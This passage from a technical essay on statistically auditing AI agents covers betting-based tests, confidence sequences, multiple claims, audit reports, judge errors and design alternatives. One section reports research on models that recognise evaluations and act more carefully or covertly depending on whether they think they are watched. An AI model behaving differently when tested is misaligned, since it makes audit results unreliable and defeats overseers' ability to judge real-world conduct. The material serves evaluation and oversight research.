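which stays below 1% up to $B = 169$. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes among its $B$ attempts. With $p = 8.8\%$, the chance is 0.8% for ten attempts and just over 1% for eleven. Over 169 attempts it would be above 99.9%. The same 40 failed attempts are therefore compatible with a negligible risk or near certainty, depending on whether the agent can save its work.

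The gap widens with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a target of 1 in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 1,200 failed attempts under full reset but 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. If only some milestones have checkpoints, the requirement falls between these two numbers, and the evaluators should concentrate their tests on the longest stretches between checkpoints.

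An attempt means one try at one milestone. Counted as complete runs from the start to the first failure, the same record covers 166 runs under full reset. The evaluators must also fix the number of tests at each milestone in advance and certify nothing after a single success. The results assume that the agent's chance at each milestone is never higher in use than in the audit, an assumption the audit doesn't test.

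### Confidence sequences

A verdict only places D's violation rate above or below 5%. To estimate the rate itself, the auditor can report a confidence sequence. The auditor opens an account against every possible value $r$ of the rate and discards a value when its account reaches 20. The values that remain at each point in the audit form the interval for that point. The account against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so with probability at least 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate.

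If the auditor spreads the bets evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, then after $n$ episodes with $k$ violations the account against $r$ holds

$$M_n(r) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k}}.$$

After the six outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the interval for D runs from 7.7% to 92.3%, which is very wide but entirely above 5%. After 100 episodes with 24 violations, it would run from 12.2% to 39.3%. An ordinary 95% interval for an audit fixed at 100 episodes would run from about 16% to 34%, so allowing the audit to stop at any time makes the interval about 50% wider.

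The interval can also determine the verdict. The agent fails if the whole interval is above the limit, passes if the whole interval is below it, and is unresolved otherwise. This method is convenient but slow to pass an agent, because the bets cover rates irrelevant to passing. With no violations, the upper end takes 158 episodes to fall below 5%, compared with 59 for the boldest compliance bet.

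*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same three-way rule with ordinary intervals. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of trials. The verdict is "inconclusive" after 50 trials and after 100, and "pass" after 200. The pass is valid if the auditor planned 200 trials from the start. But an auditor who extends the audit because the last verdict was inconclusive is looking repeatedly, which ordinary intervals don't account for. On the same 200 outcomes, a compliance account with the best bet for a 10% failure rate would hold 8.8, and it would need about 275 trials on average to reach 20.

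### Continuing an unresolved audit

Researchers often collect more data because the first batch was inconclusive. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding to collect more after checking whether their results were significant. They also quote a researcher who led a well-known study of "power posing" and later disavowed its conclusion. Her team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect along the way.

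With a test martingale, a new auditor can legitimately continue an earlier audit, as long as they take over the accounts at their current values. If the first audit ended at 0.11 after ten compliant episodes, the new auditor might be tempted to start again at 1, but this would erase the loss by raising the account about ninefold. Two separate audits, each allowed to reject when its account reaches 20, can have a 9.8% chance of at least one false rejection, and ten can have a 40% chance.

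An organisation that wants an independent second audit can plan for it by splitting the starting unit equally between the two auditors. Either auditor may then reject alone once their own account has grown by a factor of 40, without having to trust the other's records.

### Several claims at once

Auditors often test many claims together, such as one for each group of users. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies how to combine the evidence to test whether anything is wrong. At each step, the auditor receives a result from each of $k$ streams. The standard method rejects when the largest account reaches $k/\alpha$. Averaging the accounts and rejecting at $1/\alpha$ is never slower, because the average is at least the largest account divided by $k$.

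Multiplying the accounts works far better than averaging them when most streams are faulty, but far worse when few are. Bharti and colleagues therefore put half the capital on the average and half on the product. With 250 simulated streams, the product usually rejected within 50 steps when 75% were faulty, but had not rejected after 1,000 when 1% were. Their balanced test nearly matched the better method in both cases. They found the same pattern when they tested a medical image classifier on ten groups of images. The product rejected first when the classifier was biased on most groups, and the average rejected first after they corrected the bias on all but one.

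The balanced test also works when the auditor asks one probe at a time, for example by rotating through the four kinds with a bet of 4.

| Faulty kinds | Four pots, averaged | One pot | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 85 probes | Capital tends to zero | 98 probes |
| All four, each at 24% | 58 probes | 15 probes | 18 probes |

The balanced test is a good default for an auditor who has no idea how widespread a problem is.

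After a combined rejection, the auditor can name the faulty kinds by closed testing, as in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025). The auditor may name a kind if the average capital is at least 20 in every group of kinds that includes it. If the other accounts are empty, naming one kind requires capital of 80, naming two requires 60 each, naming three requires 40 each, and naming all four requires 20 each. This rule limits the chance of naming any kind wrongly to at most 5%. The earlier thresholds for the false discovery rate were lower for two or three kinds because they limit only the expected share of named kinds that are wrong.

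The wording of a pass also affects how many episodes the audit needs. "All four kinds are within the limit" is one claim and needs 59 compliant episodes per kind. A report that gives a separate verdict for each kind can be wrong in four places, so each account must reach 80, which takes 86 compliant episodes. The threshold doesn't also have to double to cover both "pass" and "fail", since only one of those can be wrong for any one kind.

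### If the capital falls after reaching 20

Suppose the auditor fails the agent when the capital is 56.6, but keeps going and sees five compliant episodes. The capital falls to 18.5, but the verdict still stands because the capital has already reached 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that ever happening.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built this rule into their software, which certifies that a system's success rate is above a minimum. They tested it by running a certified system through 340 consecutive failures, and the certificate stayed in force. This is statistically correct, because the certificate rejects the hypothesis that the success rate was at or below the minimum throughout. But nobody should deploy a system that has just failed 340 times in a row. The report should therefore include everything recorded after the threshold was reached, and a claim about the system's current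 state needs a new test.

The highest capital so far is not an e-value. It starts at 1 and can only rise, so its expected value under the null hypothesis is above the permitted 1 unless it never moves at all. *Dynamic $e$-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) makes this argument for any e-process that never falls. The excess can be enormous. If the bets are fair and the capital moves in small steps towards zero, the chance that its peak exceeds $x$ is close to $1/x$, and the expected peak is then about

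$$1 + \int_1^\infty \frac{dx}{x} = \infty.$$

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) also notes that this expected value can tend to infinity.

This matters when people combine audits. One divided by the peak is a valid p-value, so a peak of 56.6 gives a p-value of 1.8%. But multiplying the peaks of two independent audits and rejecting at 20 can produce a false rejection with probability

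$$\frac{1 + \ln 20}{20} \approx 20\%.$$

Averaging the peaks of several accounts has a similar problem, because the accounts may have peaked at different times. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) proves that the usual rule for controlling the false discovery rate loses its guarantee if the auditor applies it to peaks.

An auditor who wants to keep evidence from an earlier peak can convert it with an *adjuster*, a function that lowers the peak enough to make it an e-process again. For example, $\sqrt{x} - 1$ turns a peak of 56.6 into 6.5, and a peak would have to reach 441 to yield 20. Because this reduction is so large, it is usually better to stop betting once the capital reaches the threshold, which preserves its full value.

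### What to put in the report

Bhardwaj and colleagues committed their hypotheses, sample sizes, model settings and stopping rule to a time-stamped repository before they generated any results for their main test. An adaptive auditor can't list the probes or the stopping time in advance, but can time-stamp the claim, the error level and the starting capital, and record each bet before its outcome. With that log, a reader can recompute the capital after each bet and check that no bet came after its outcome.

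The log must include abandoned probes, missing outcomes and any earlier audits of the same claim. The reason for stopping does not affect the error guarantee, but it helps readers interpret an unresolved verdict, because an audit that ran out of money is different from one that stopped at 11.8 because the developer objected.

Here is an entry for the six-episode audit of D:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
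| Claim | In situations of kind D, this version of the agent, with the listed tools and settings, deletes a file without asking in at most 5% of episodes, whatever happened in earlier episodes. |
| Error level | 5%, with a threshold of 20 for each verdict. The auditor chose D before the first episode and tested no other claim. |
| Betting rule | "Fail" account: a bet of 4 on every episode. "Pass" account: a bet of 0.5 on every episode. |
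| Probe policy | Each prompt is a random draw from logged requests of kind D, with no redraws. |
| Full log | Outcomes: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. "Fail" account: 0.80, 0.64, 3.07, 2.46, 11.8, 56.6. "Pass" account at the end: 0.16. No missing outcomes and no earlier audits. Transcripts attached. |
| Reason for stopping | The "fail" account passed 20 after episode 6. |
| Verdict | Fail. The agent's violation rate in D is above 5%. The audit did not test A, B or C, or the average over real use. |

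If the money had run out after episode 5, the last two rows would read "The budget is spent. The audit is unresolved, with the 'fail' account at 11.8 and the 'pass' account at 0.30, and another auditor may continue both."

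## How the guarantee can fail in practice

An auditor can compute the capital correctly after every episode and still reach false verdicts far more than 5% of the time. Ville's inequality requires that, under the null hypothesis, each bet has an expected profit of zero or less given everything the auditor knew when placing it. The test also assumes that every score is correct, and its result applies only to the agent as it behaved during the audit. Any of these conditions can fail without producing unusual values of the capital.

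### One coin behind every outcome

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a simple example of harmful dependence. Their test certifies a system by betting on its successes, here against the claim that it succeeds at most half the time. Suppose one toss of a hidden coin decides every mission, so that heads means they all succeed and tails means they all fail. Each mission taken alone has a success probability of 1/2, which is within the claimed limit. With a bet of 1, a success multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a failure multiplies it by 0.5. The first bet is fair, but its outcome reveals the coin, so the average capital after two missions is

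$$\tfrac12\,(1.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 1.25.$$

After heads, the capital passes 20 at the eighth mission, when it reaches $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. The test therefore issues a false certificate half the time. The null hypothesis requires the limit to hold for the probability given the past, but the coin satisfies it only on average over histories.

Ordinary engineering could produce the same fault. Suppose the provider runs two builds of the file-managing agent and permanently assigns each customer account to one of them. A fifth of accounts get a build that breaks the rule in 24% of D's episodes, and the rest get a build that breaks it in 0.25%. Averaged over accounts, D's rate is exactly 5%. An auditor who works from a single account will eventually fail the service about 20% of the time with a bet of 4, or eventually pass it about 80% of the time with a bet of 0.5 on compliance.

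An auditor can detect this problem only by comparing several accounts. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own data for serial dependence by correlating each outcome with those up to ten missions earlier. In the worst of 19 series, the dependence would make ordinary confidence intervals about 7% too narrow, which is harmless for their conclusions. But the same check would find nothing in the example with two builds, because outcomes within one account are independent. To avoid the problem, the auditor can open a new account for every episode, so that each episode has a 5% chance of a violation regardless of earlier outcomes, or limit the claim to the build that this account receives.

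Related prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If an auditor draws one request at random and then writes nine variants of it, a violation on the original makes violations on the variants more likely. The guarantee still holds under the every-probe claim, which limits the rate on each variant separately. Under the subgroup claim, the nine variants are not fresh draws, so the auditor should place one bet on the share of violations in the whole batch. Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping them by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

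Dependence is harmless for a "fail" verdict if it never raises the violation probability above the limit, as when an agent becomes more careful after each violation. For a "pass" verdict, it is harmless if, under that verdict's null hypothesis, it never lowers the probability below the limit.

### Agents that remember or change

Some agents keep notes between conversations, and providers update models without warning. An auditor can still test a claim about such an agent if the claim is that, after every history, the agent breaks the rule with probability at most 5%, whatever it remembers and whichever version is running. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues impose the same condition for agents with memory, where the complete history includes the contents of the memory and the state of the surrounding software.

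A "fail" verdict on that claim is sound, but the auditor may have caused the failure. Suppose the auditor approves every deletion in the first 20 episodes. The agent notes that this user always approves and stops asking. The agent has broken the rule, but the result is weak evidence of how it treats a new user.

Some claims make no sense for a changing agent, such as an estimate of "the" violation rate, which assumes that there is only one rate. Ameur and colleagues state that their confidence sequences require a frozen agent and independently drawn tasks. They exclude updates during the audit and data that mix several agents.

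A "pass" verdict for the current version is also unsafe if some of the evidence comes from an older one. With a bet of 0.5 on compliance, an agent passes after 122 compliant episodes. Suppose the first 115 come from a version that never breaks the rule, and the provider then switches to one with a 24% violation rate. The new version has about a 15% chance of completing the next seven episodes without a violation, in which case it passes and the record looks the same as that of any other clean audit.

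The remedy is to log the version identifier with every episode and open a new account, starting at 1, whenever the identifier changes. Each version then has its own claim and its own 5% error level. Bhardwaj and colleagues also treat a model upgrade as the end of a certificate, and warn against software that silently carries one across an upgrade. If the auditor can't reset the agent's memory, they can treat a whole series of conversations with a fresh copy as one episode, with an outcome of 1 if any conversation contains a violation.

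### Errors in the auditor's records

The most damaging mistake is to set a bet after seeing its outcome. Suppose an auditor hesitates between a bet of 1 and a bet of 4, and afterwards writes down whichever turned out better. A violation then multiplies the capital by 4.8, while a compliant episode costs only 5%. If the agent's true rate is exactly 5%, the expected factor is

$$0.05 \times 4.8 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 1.14.$$

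The capital grows by 14% per episode on average, and its logarithm also grows, so the auditor is certain to reject eventually, typically after about 100 episodes. A reader of the log would notice that the large bets coincide with the violations. Automatic time stamps prevent the error if the software does not start an episode until it has stored the bet.

Dropping failed runs can make a sound agent fail the audit. Suppose half of the compliant episodes end in an empty reply, and the auditor discards them as technical failures. An agent with a true violation rate of 5% then has a rate of about 9.5% among the remaining episodes, and a bet of 1 is certain to reject it in the long run.

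Bhardwaj and colleagues had many missing outcomes in one part of their study, where they lost 1,365 (68%) of 2,000 planned missions with a model from Meta. All but 13 of the losses were empty replies. A model that returns nothing might well have failed the mission, so they treat the remaining 635 missions as a selected sample. In another part, with a model from xAI, they lost 99 of 2,000 missions, almost all because the provider limited the number of requests. They consider those losses harmless because they were unrelated to the model's behavior. An auditor therefore needs to log the reason for each missing outcome as well as the number missing.

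Redrawing the claim in hindsight is harder to spot. Suppose 20 episodes in D contain three violations, which leaves the capital at 2.5 with a bet of 4. The auditor then notices that all three came from the five requests that mentioned duplicate files. If the auditor redefines the claim as "requests that mention duplicates" and recomputes the capital from those five episodes, it rises to

$$4.8^3 \times 0.8^2 \approx 71.$$

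The new category may well be the real source of the trouble, but the auditor has to test it on new episodes. A definition dated later than the outcomes it covers is evidence that the auditor tested the category on old ones.

The same freedom exists in the choice of statistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues registered one measure of dependence in advance, then gave most weight to another after seeing the data. They disclosed the change, evaluated the registered hypothesis with the registered measure, and reported all five measures for every comparison, so readers can judge how much the choice mattered.

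An auditor may also act on information that the test does not allow for. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* demonstrates this with a test of whether a series of zeros and ones is random. The test scores each outcome by how unusual it is, and its guarantee covers only stopping rules based on those scores. The researchers generated 10,000 random series and stopped each one after five zeros in a row, a rule based on the outcomes themselves. The average evidence was 1.39, although the average for a valid test can't exceed 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

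The betting test for the file-managing agent bets on the outcomes directly, so stopping after five compliant episodes is safe. Reading transcripts is also safe if the agent resets and doesn't change. But an auditor might hear that the provider has put a faulty build online for the afternoon, and raise the bet. The null hypothesis then has to hold given that information too. If the claim concerns the agent's average over a week, the auditor can win money even when the claim is true. The auditor should either ignore the tip, or log it and word the claim so that it covers the afternoon. The adjusters used for past peaks have also been shown to repair a test whose decisions drew on more information than it allowed for.

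### Automated judges

Few auditors can afford to have a person score every episode, so many use a second language model as a judge. If the agent's true rate is $p$, the judge catches a share $s$ of violations and correctly clears a share $t$ of compliant episodes, then the rate in the record is

$$p\,s + (1-p)(1-t).$$

A judge that wrongly flags 5% of compliant episodes can make an agent with a 1% violation rate appear to break the rule about 6% of the time. With a small bet, such as 0.2, the capital then grows in the long run until the auditor rejects a true claim.

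Some evaluators measure $s$ and $t$ once on a hand-labelled sample and then correct every result with those two numbers. Ameur and colleagues show how this goes wrong when the judge's errors depend on the trajectory. If the calibration sample gives $s_0$ and $t_0$ but the judge's accuracy on this agent's episodes is $s^*$ and $t^*$, the corrected rate is off by

$$\frac{p\,(s^* - s_0) + (1-p)(t_0 - t^*)}{s_0 + t_0 - 1}.$$

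Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations in short calibration episodes but only 40% in D's long ones, and clears 98% of compliant episodes in both. If D's true violation rate is 24%, the judge flags about 11.1% of its episodes. The correction lowers this to 10.4% because it uses the error rates from calibration, at which false alarms would outnumber missed violations.

Differences this large may be realistic. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three automated judges of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of successful trajectories in the shortest third, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they note that it doesn't prove that length itself causes the errors.

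Their main experiment compared four simulated agents over 250 repetitions. The two-number correction used the exact average error rates from calibration, so any remaining error came from applying those averages to different trajectories.

| | Two-number correction | Correction with random human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 24.5 points | Below 0.3 points |
| How often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate | 1.6% | 94% to 95% |

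The two-number correction never ranked the four agents correctly. These results support the formula well, but they don't show how often real judges are this bad. The benchmark is partly synthetic, uses no live judges, and treats expert labels as the truth.

Adding judges is not a dependable fix. A majority vote of independent, equally accurate judges catches more violations than a single judge only if each judge catches more than half of them. If three independent judges each catch 40% of the violations in long episodes, their majority catches only 35%. Judges built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

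Conventional scoring code can fail too. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two parts of an earlier version of their software stored the same information in different formats. As a result, a rule about personal data worked correctly when the software enforced it but always came out as false when the software measured compliance. The software produced a wrong compliance rate and no error message.

For a "fail" verdict, the auditor can have a person confirm every violation that the judge reports before updating the capital. The remaining errors are missed violations, which only lower the capital. Missed violations can lead to a false "pass" verdict, however, so for that verdict people also have to check a random sample of the episodes that the judge cleared. Each episode's probability of selection must be known and no lower than a set minimum.

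### When real use differs from the audit

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' bounds for dangerous tasks assume that, after any history in real use, the agent's chance of success at each milestone is no higher than in the audit. This condition, which they call the *transport assumption*, is untested.

The assumption can fail even when every measured rate is correct. Suppose a hidden condition, such as whether a stolen password still works, determines whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail, and it holds in 5% of campaigns. An audit that starts each attempt in a fresh campaign would measure a 5% success rate at each of two milestones. If the attempts were independent, an agent that must pass both milestones with one attempt at each would finish 0.25% of the time. In a real campaign it would finish 5% of the time, because both attempts depend on the same condition.

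More calculation on the same record can't solve this problem. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, consider a safe and a harmful future that produce identical audit records. Any rule that sees only the record must approve the agent equally often in both. If the rule declines to decide with probability $r$, its error rate in at least one of the two futures is at least

$$\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

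A rule that declines 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two futures. Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of futures in simulated settings, including access control and scheduling, and confirmed that nine decision rules could not distinguish the two futures in a pair. They designed the pairs to have this property, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such pairs are in practice.

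Fresh outcomes from real use can distinguish the two futures. Behera and Payal's monitor keeps a running interval for the rate of harm in each group of users, and approves the agent only when every group's interval lies within the limit. With 20,000 attempted observations, it was right about all 272 pairs. In harder tests, they varied the harm rate's distance from a 15% limit, the size of the smallest group and the share of outcomes the monitor could see. The monitor gave reliable answers within 20,000 observations for only four of the 18 combinations. Rare groups and small differences from the limit therefore remain hard to judge after deployment too.

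### Models that recognise tests

An agent can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the file-managing agent recognises 90% of the auditor's D episodes as tests and always asks before deleting in those. In the rest it breaks the rule 24% of the time, as it does with real users. The audit would measure a violation rate of 2.4%, and an auditor who bets 0.5 on compliance would pass D after about 350 episodes. That result would be valid for the agent's behaviour during the audit but not for D in real use.

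In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published evidence on this from models they had trained not to take covert actions. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may come from the models recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly.

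Later work has measured recognition in more models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use. The probability that a model gave a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

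Those figures measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a provider's traffic.

Models sometimes mention being tested without being asked. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *The Evaluation Differential*, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests. The paper says models likely sometimes recognise a test without writing it down, so counting remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests.

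The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models shown. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. Recognition clearly matters for some models and tasks, but an auditor can't assume the effect's size or direction. A model might even behave worse in a test because it expects no real consequences.

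*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

An auditor can reduce the risk by replaying logged requests with realistic files and tools, and can measure how easily models recognise the probes. Li and colleagues recommend publishing this measurement alongside safety results. They also found that models tend to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more realistic than others, so the real transcripts in the comparison should come from the same model family as the agent under test. Even a low recognition score does not prove the transport assumption, and monitoring the agent in real use tests it more directly.

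### Checks an auditor can run

The auditor can test the whole procedure by simulation before the real audit. A random number generator replaces the agent and produces violations at exactly the tolerated rate in every kind of situation. The rest of the software stays the same, including the rules for choosing probes, placing bets, handling missing outcomes and stopping. The auditor then runs thousands of simulated audits and counts how many reach 20.

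Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their certificate's false-alarm rate on 8,000 streams of 500 missions each. They set the true success rate at 80%, the level the certificate has to rule out, and tried six bets across the allowed range. The highest false-alarm rate was 4.7%. Chance can move the measured rate by about 0.7 percentage points with 8,000 streams, but by more than six with only 100.

For the file-managing agent, the simulated rate in all four kinds would be 5%. With one pot and a bet of 4, about 2.7% of long audits should end in a false "fail". If the software let the auditor choose between bets of 1 and 4 after seeing the outcome, that figure would rise towards 100%. An aggressive rule, such as always returning to the kind with the most violations, is a reasonable stand-in for a person's hunches, which nobody can simulate.

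An audit can also lose the guarantee by using the wrong kind of interval. Ameur and colleagues followed 200 simulated streams for up to 3,000 episodes and recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each episode. The interval contained the true value after every episode in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence.

These simulations use outcomes from a generator that the auditor controls, so they can't reveal memory or updates in the real agent. For that, the auditor can rerun a fixed set of probes in a new random order. If the agent resets and doesn't change, a probe's position shouldn't matter. Suppose a rerun of 50 prompts from D produces six violations, all in the first 25 episodes. If position had no effect, that would happen with probability

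$$\binom{25}{6} \Big/ \binom{50}{6} \approx 1.1\%.$$

The auditor should then suspect that the agent has learned from the probes or that the provider has changed it. The auditor can't use the original audit for this comparison, because the later probes in that audit were chosen in response to earlier violations.

Mixing the order from the start is better still. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the conditions of their experiment one after another, over about four hours on a single day. They regard this as a weakness, because a change by the provider partway through could look like a difference between conditions. But their control was a pair of agents that stayed the same in every condition, and none of 15 comparisons of that pair showed a difference. An auditor could also spread a few unchanging control probes through the audit.

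The last check is for a person to rescore a random sample of episodes by hand without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge misses violations in 1% of the episodes it clears, a random sample of 299 cleared episodes has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Every reported violation should also be rechecked, because one mistake can change the verdict. In the six-episode audit of D, three violations brought the capital to 56.6. If the judge was wrong about any one of them, the capital ends at 9.4 without ever reaching 20, and the verdict changes from "fail" to "unresolved".

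## Choosing between a martingale test and other designs

An auditor who doesn't need every freedom that a test martingale allows can often reach a verdict sooner with another design.

### A fixed number of probes

Suppose the auditor already suspects D, plans 16 probes there, and will fail the agent for three or more violations. This test raises a false alarm 4.3% of the time when the true violation rate is 5%. It detects D's 24% violation rate 78% of the time, compared with 61% by episode 16 for the betting test with a bet of 4.

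The auditor can stop the fixed test at the third violation without changing the error rate, because later episodes can't undo that result. At a 24% violation rate, this cuts the average length from 16 episodes to 11. The betting test has no fixed end and eventually detects the failure, after about 15 episodes on average, or 18 with overshoot. If the auditor caps it at 25 episodes, it detects the failure 80% of the time and takes 14 episodes on average.

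Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2024), in *Safe Testing*, found a similar pattern for normally distributed outcomes. An e-value computed only once, at the end, needed 2.2 times as much data as the best fixed-size test with 80% power. With early stopping, the e-value test needed about 20% less data on average than the fixed-size test, but researchers had to budget for about 40% more. The average saving also depends on the agent having a flaw, because an audit of a sound agent usually runs to its sample-size cap.

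These comparisons assume that the auditor knew to look at D. Under the every-probe claim, the fixed test allows a free choice of probes, because each episode has at most a 5% chance of a violation given the past, and three violations in 16 are therefore no more likely than with independent 5% chances. But if the auditor spreads the 16 episodes evenly over the four kinds of probe, the test finds the failure only 7% of the time. To test each kind separately and still have a 78% chance of catching D, the auditor could run 26 episodes per kind, or 104 in total, and fail any kind with five violations. The betting auditor who keeps probing the kind with the most capital needs about 33 episodes on average.

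A fixed plan also depends on a guess about the violation rate. The 16-probe test catches an agent with a 10% rate only 21% of the time. A 150-episode plan that rejects at 13 violations catches that agent 75% of the time, but it needs 54 episodes on average to fail an agent with a 24% rate, even if the auditor stops at the 13th violation. A betting auditor who splits the capital equally between bets of 1 and 4 needs about 18 episodes at a 24% rate and about 179 at 10%, not counting overshoot.

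The fixed test can't be extended. In betting terms, the auditor stakes the whole unit on seeing three or more violations in 16 episodes, and a win pays about 23 units. If only two occur, the auditor has nothing left to bet. An auditor who then reruns the test on 16 fresh episodes has an 8.4% chance of a false alarm over the two attempts.

### Planned looks

Group-sequential tests, which are common in clinical trials, divide the error level among a planned series of looks. For D, the auditor could look after 12 episodes and reject at three violations, then look after 26 and reject at four. The overall false-alarm rate is 4.7%, and the test detects D's 24% rate 91% of the time. If the auditor stops as soon as the verdict is certain, an audit at that rate takes 14 episodes on average. The betting test needs a cap of 38 episodes for the same power and takes 16 on average.

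If the auditor can commit to a maximum length, this design beats the betting test on both counts. A more flexible version, called alpha spending, fixes how much of the 5% error allowance the auditor may use by each stage of the audit. The auditor can then change when to look at the results, provided the results don't influence the timing. The drawback is that little of the allowance remains for extending the audit at the end of the plan. In this example, only 0.3 percentage points remain after episode 26, which is too little for a useful extension.

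Wald's sequential test lets the auditor look after every episode but fixes when the audit must stop. For 80% power, the auditor rejects when the capital reaches 16 instead of 20, and gives up when it falls to about 0.21. By Wald's approximation, an audit of D then takes about nine episodes. As Grünwald and colleagues point out, the auditor can use 16 instead of 20 only because the audit has to stop at either boundary. With a bet of 4, the audit ends without a rejection if the first seven episodes are compliant, which happens 15% of the time with D.

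### A stricter threshold at every sample size

An auditor who wants no maximum length can still use ordinary p-values by making the threshold stricter as the audit goes on. If the threshold after $n$ episodes is $\alpha/(n(n+1))$, the chance of ever rejecting falsely is at most

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{\alpha}{n(n+1)} = \alpha\left[\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12-\tfrac13\right) + \dots\right] = \alpha.$$

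A *union bound* adds up the error probabilities of all the looks at the data, as if no two errors could occur together. The auditor can look, stop and extend at will, and needs only a valid p-value for each sample size, so the method is useful for a statistic with no known test martingale.

The bound is loose because successive looks share most of their data. In D, the auditor would need three violations in the first 5 episodes, five in the first 12 or seven in the first 22 to reject. If violations occurred at an even rate of 24%, the auditor would reject at the eleventh violation, around episode 46, while the betting auditor would reject at the fourth, around episode 17. The actual false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, less than a tenth of the 5% the auditor was willing to accept.

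Looking less often recovers most of the loss. If the auditor looks only after 16, 32, 64 and so on episodes, and uses significance level $\alpha/(j(j+1))$ at look $j$, the thresholds are four violations in 16 episodes and six in 32. This test has an 83% chance of finding D's failure by episode 32, compared with 87% for the betting test, so the doubling schedule is a reasonable alternative.

### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

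An auditor can also search without any rules and then test one suspicion on fresh episodes. During the search, the auditor may rewrite prompts, discard runs and redefine a category. None of this affects the error rate of the confirmatory test, as long as the auditor fixes the claim and the test procedure before that test starts and reports every confirmatory test attempted.

The drawback is that the exploratory outcomes don't count as evidence. Suppose the auditor runs four episodes of each kind, then gives the worst-looking kind the 16-probe test, breaking ties at random. The auditor picks D 71% of the time, so the full procedure finds the failure 56% of the time, using 32 episodes. Doubling the exploration raises this to 68%, using 48 episodes. The betting auditor who follows the capital needs about 33 episodes on average, so the designs are probably close for short audits.

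The difference grows when the confirmation fails. The auditor can run a second confirmation only if part of the 5% was reserved for it. If each of two attempts gets 2.5%, the 16-probe test must require four violations, and its power in D falls from 78% to 56%. A test martingale avoids this because the auditor can continue an unresolved test.

The auditor can instead start with a fixed audit large enough to support any later choice. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It samples every combination of state and action equally often, which bounds the model's error everywhere at once. The agent can then use that bound for any number of comparisons, even those suggested by earlier results, although any further estimation errors still add up. For the four kinds of probe, the paper's formula would require about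 100 episodes per kind to separate a 24% rate from 5%. The exact test above needs 26 per kind because it uses the specific form of the data.

### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

Suppose the developer says that D is repaired, and the auditor sees 79 compliant episodes followed by one violation. A pass requires rejecting the null hypothesis that the violation rate is at least 5%. If the auditor planned to run 80 episodes, the p-value is 8.6%. If the auditor planned to stop at the first violation, it is 1.7%. The p-values differ only because of the auditor's plan, since the agent's behavior is the same in both cases.

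Many Bayesian statisticians consider this absurd. They appeal to the *likelihood principle*, which holds that all the evidence in the data about an unknown rate $p$ lies in the probability of those data as a function of $p$. That function is $p(1-p)^{79}$ under either plan, so the plan should make no difference. A Bayesian auditor combines this function with a *prior*, a distribution for the rate chosen before the audit, to get a *posterior* distribution. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the agent is within the 5% limit is 92% under both plans.

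A Bayesian analysis lets the auditor look, stop and extend freely, and it gives the probability that the agent is within the limit, which is what most readers would want to know. Ramdas and colleagues agree that planned peeking doesn't affect Bayesian inference if the prior expresses the statistician's beliefs before seeing any data. They warn that problems arise when people use default priors to test hypotheses that cover many distributions. Before the first episode in the running example, the uniform prior already gives a 95% probability that the rate is above 5%.

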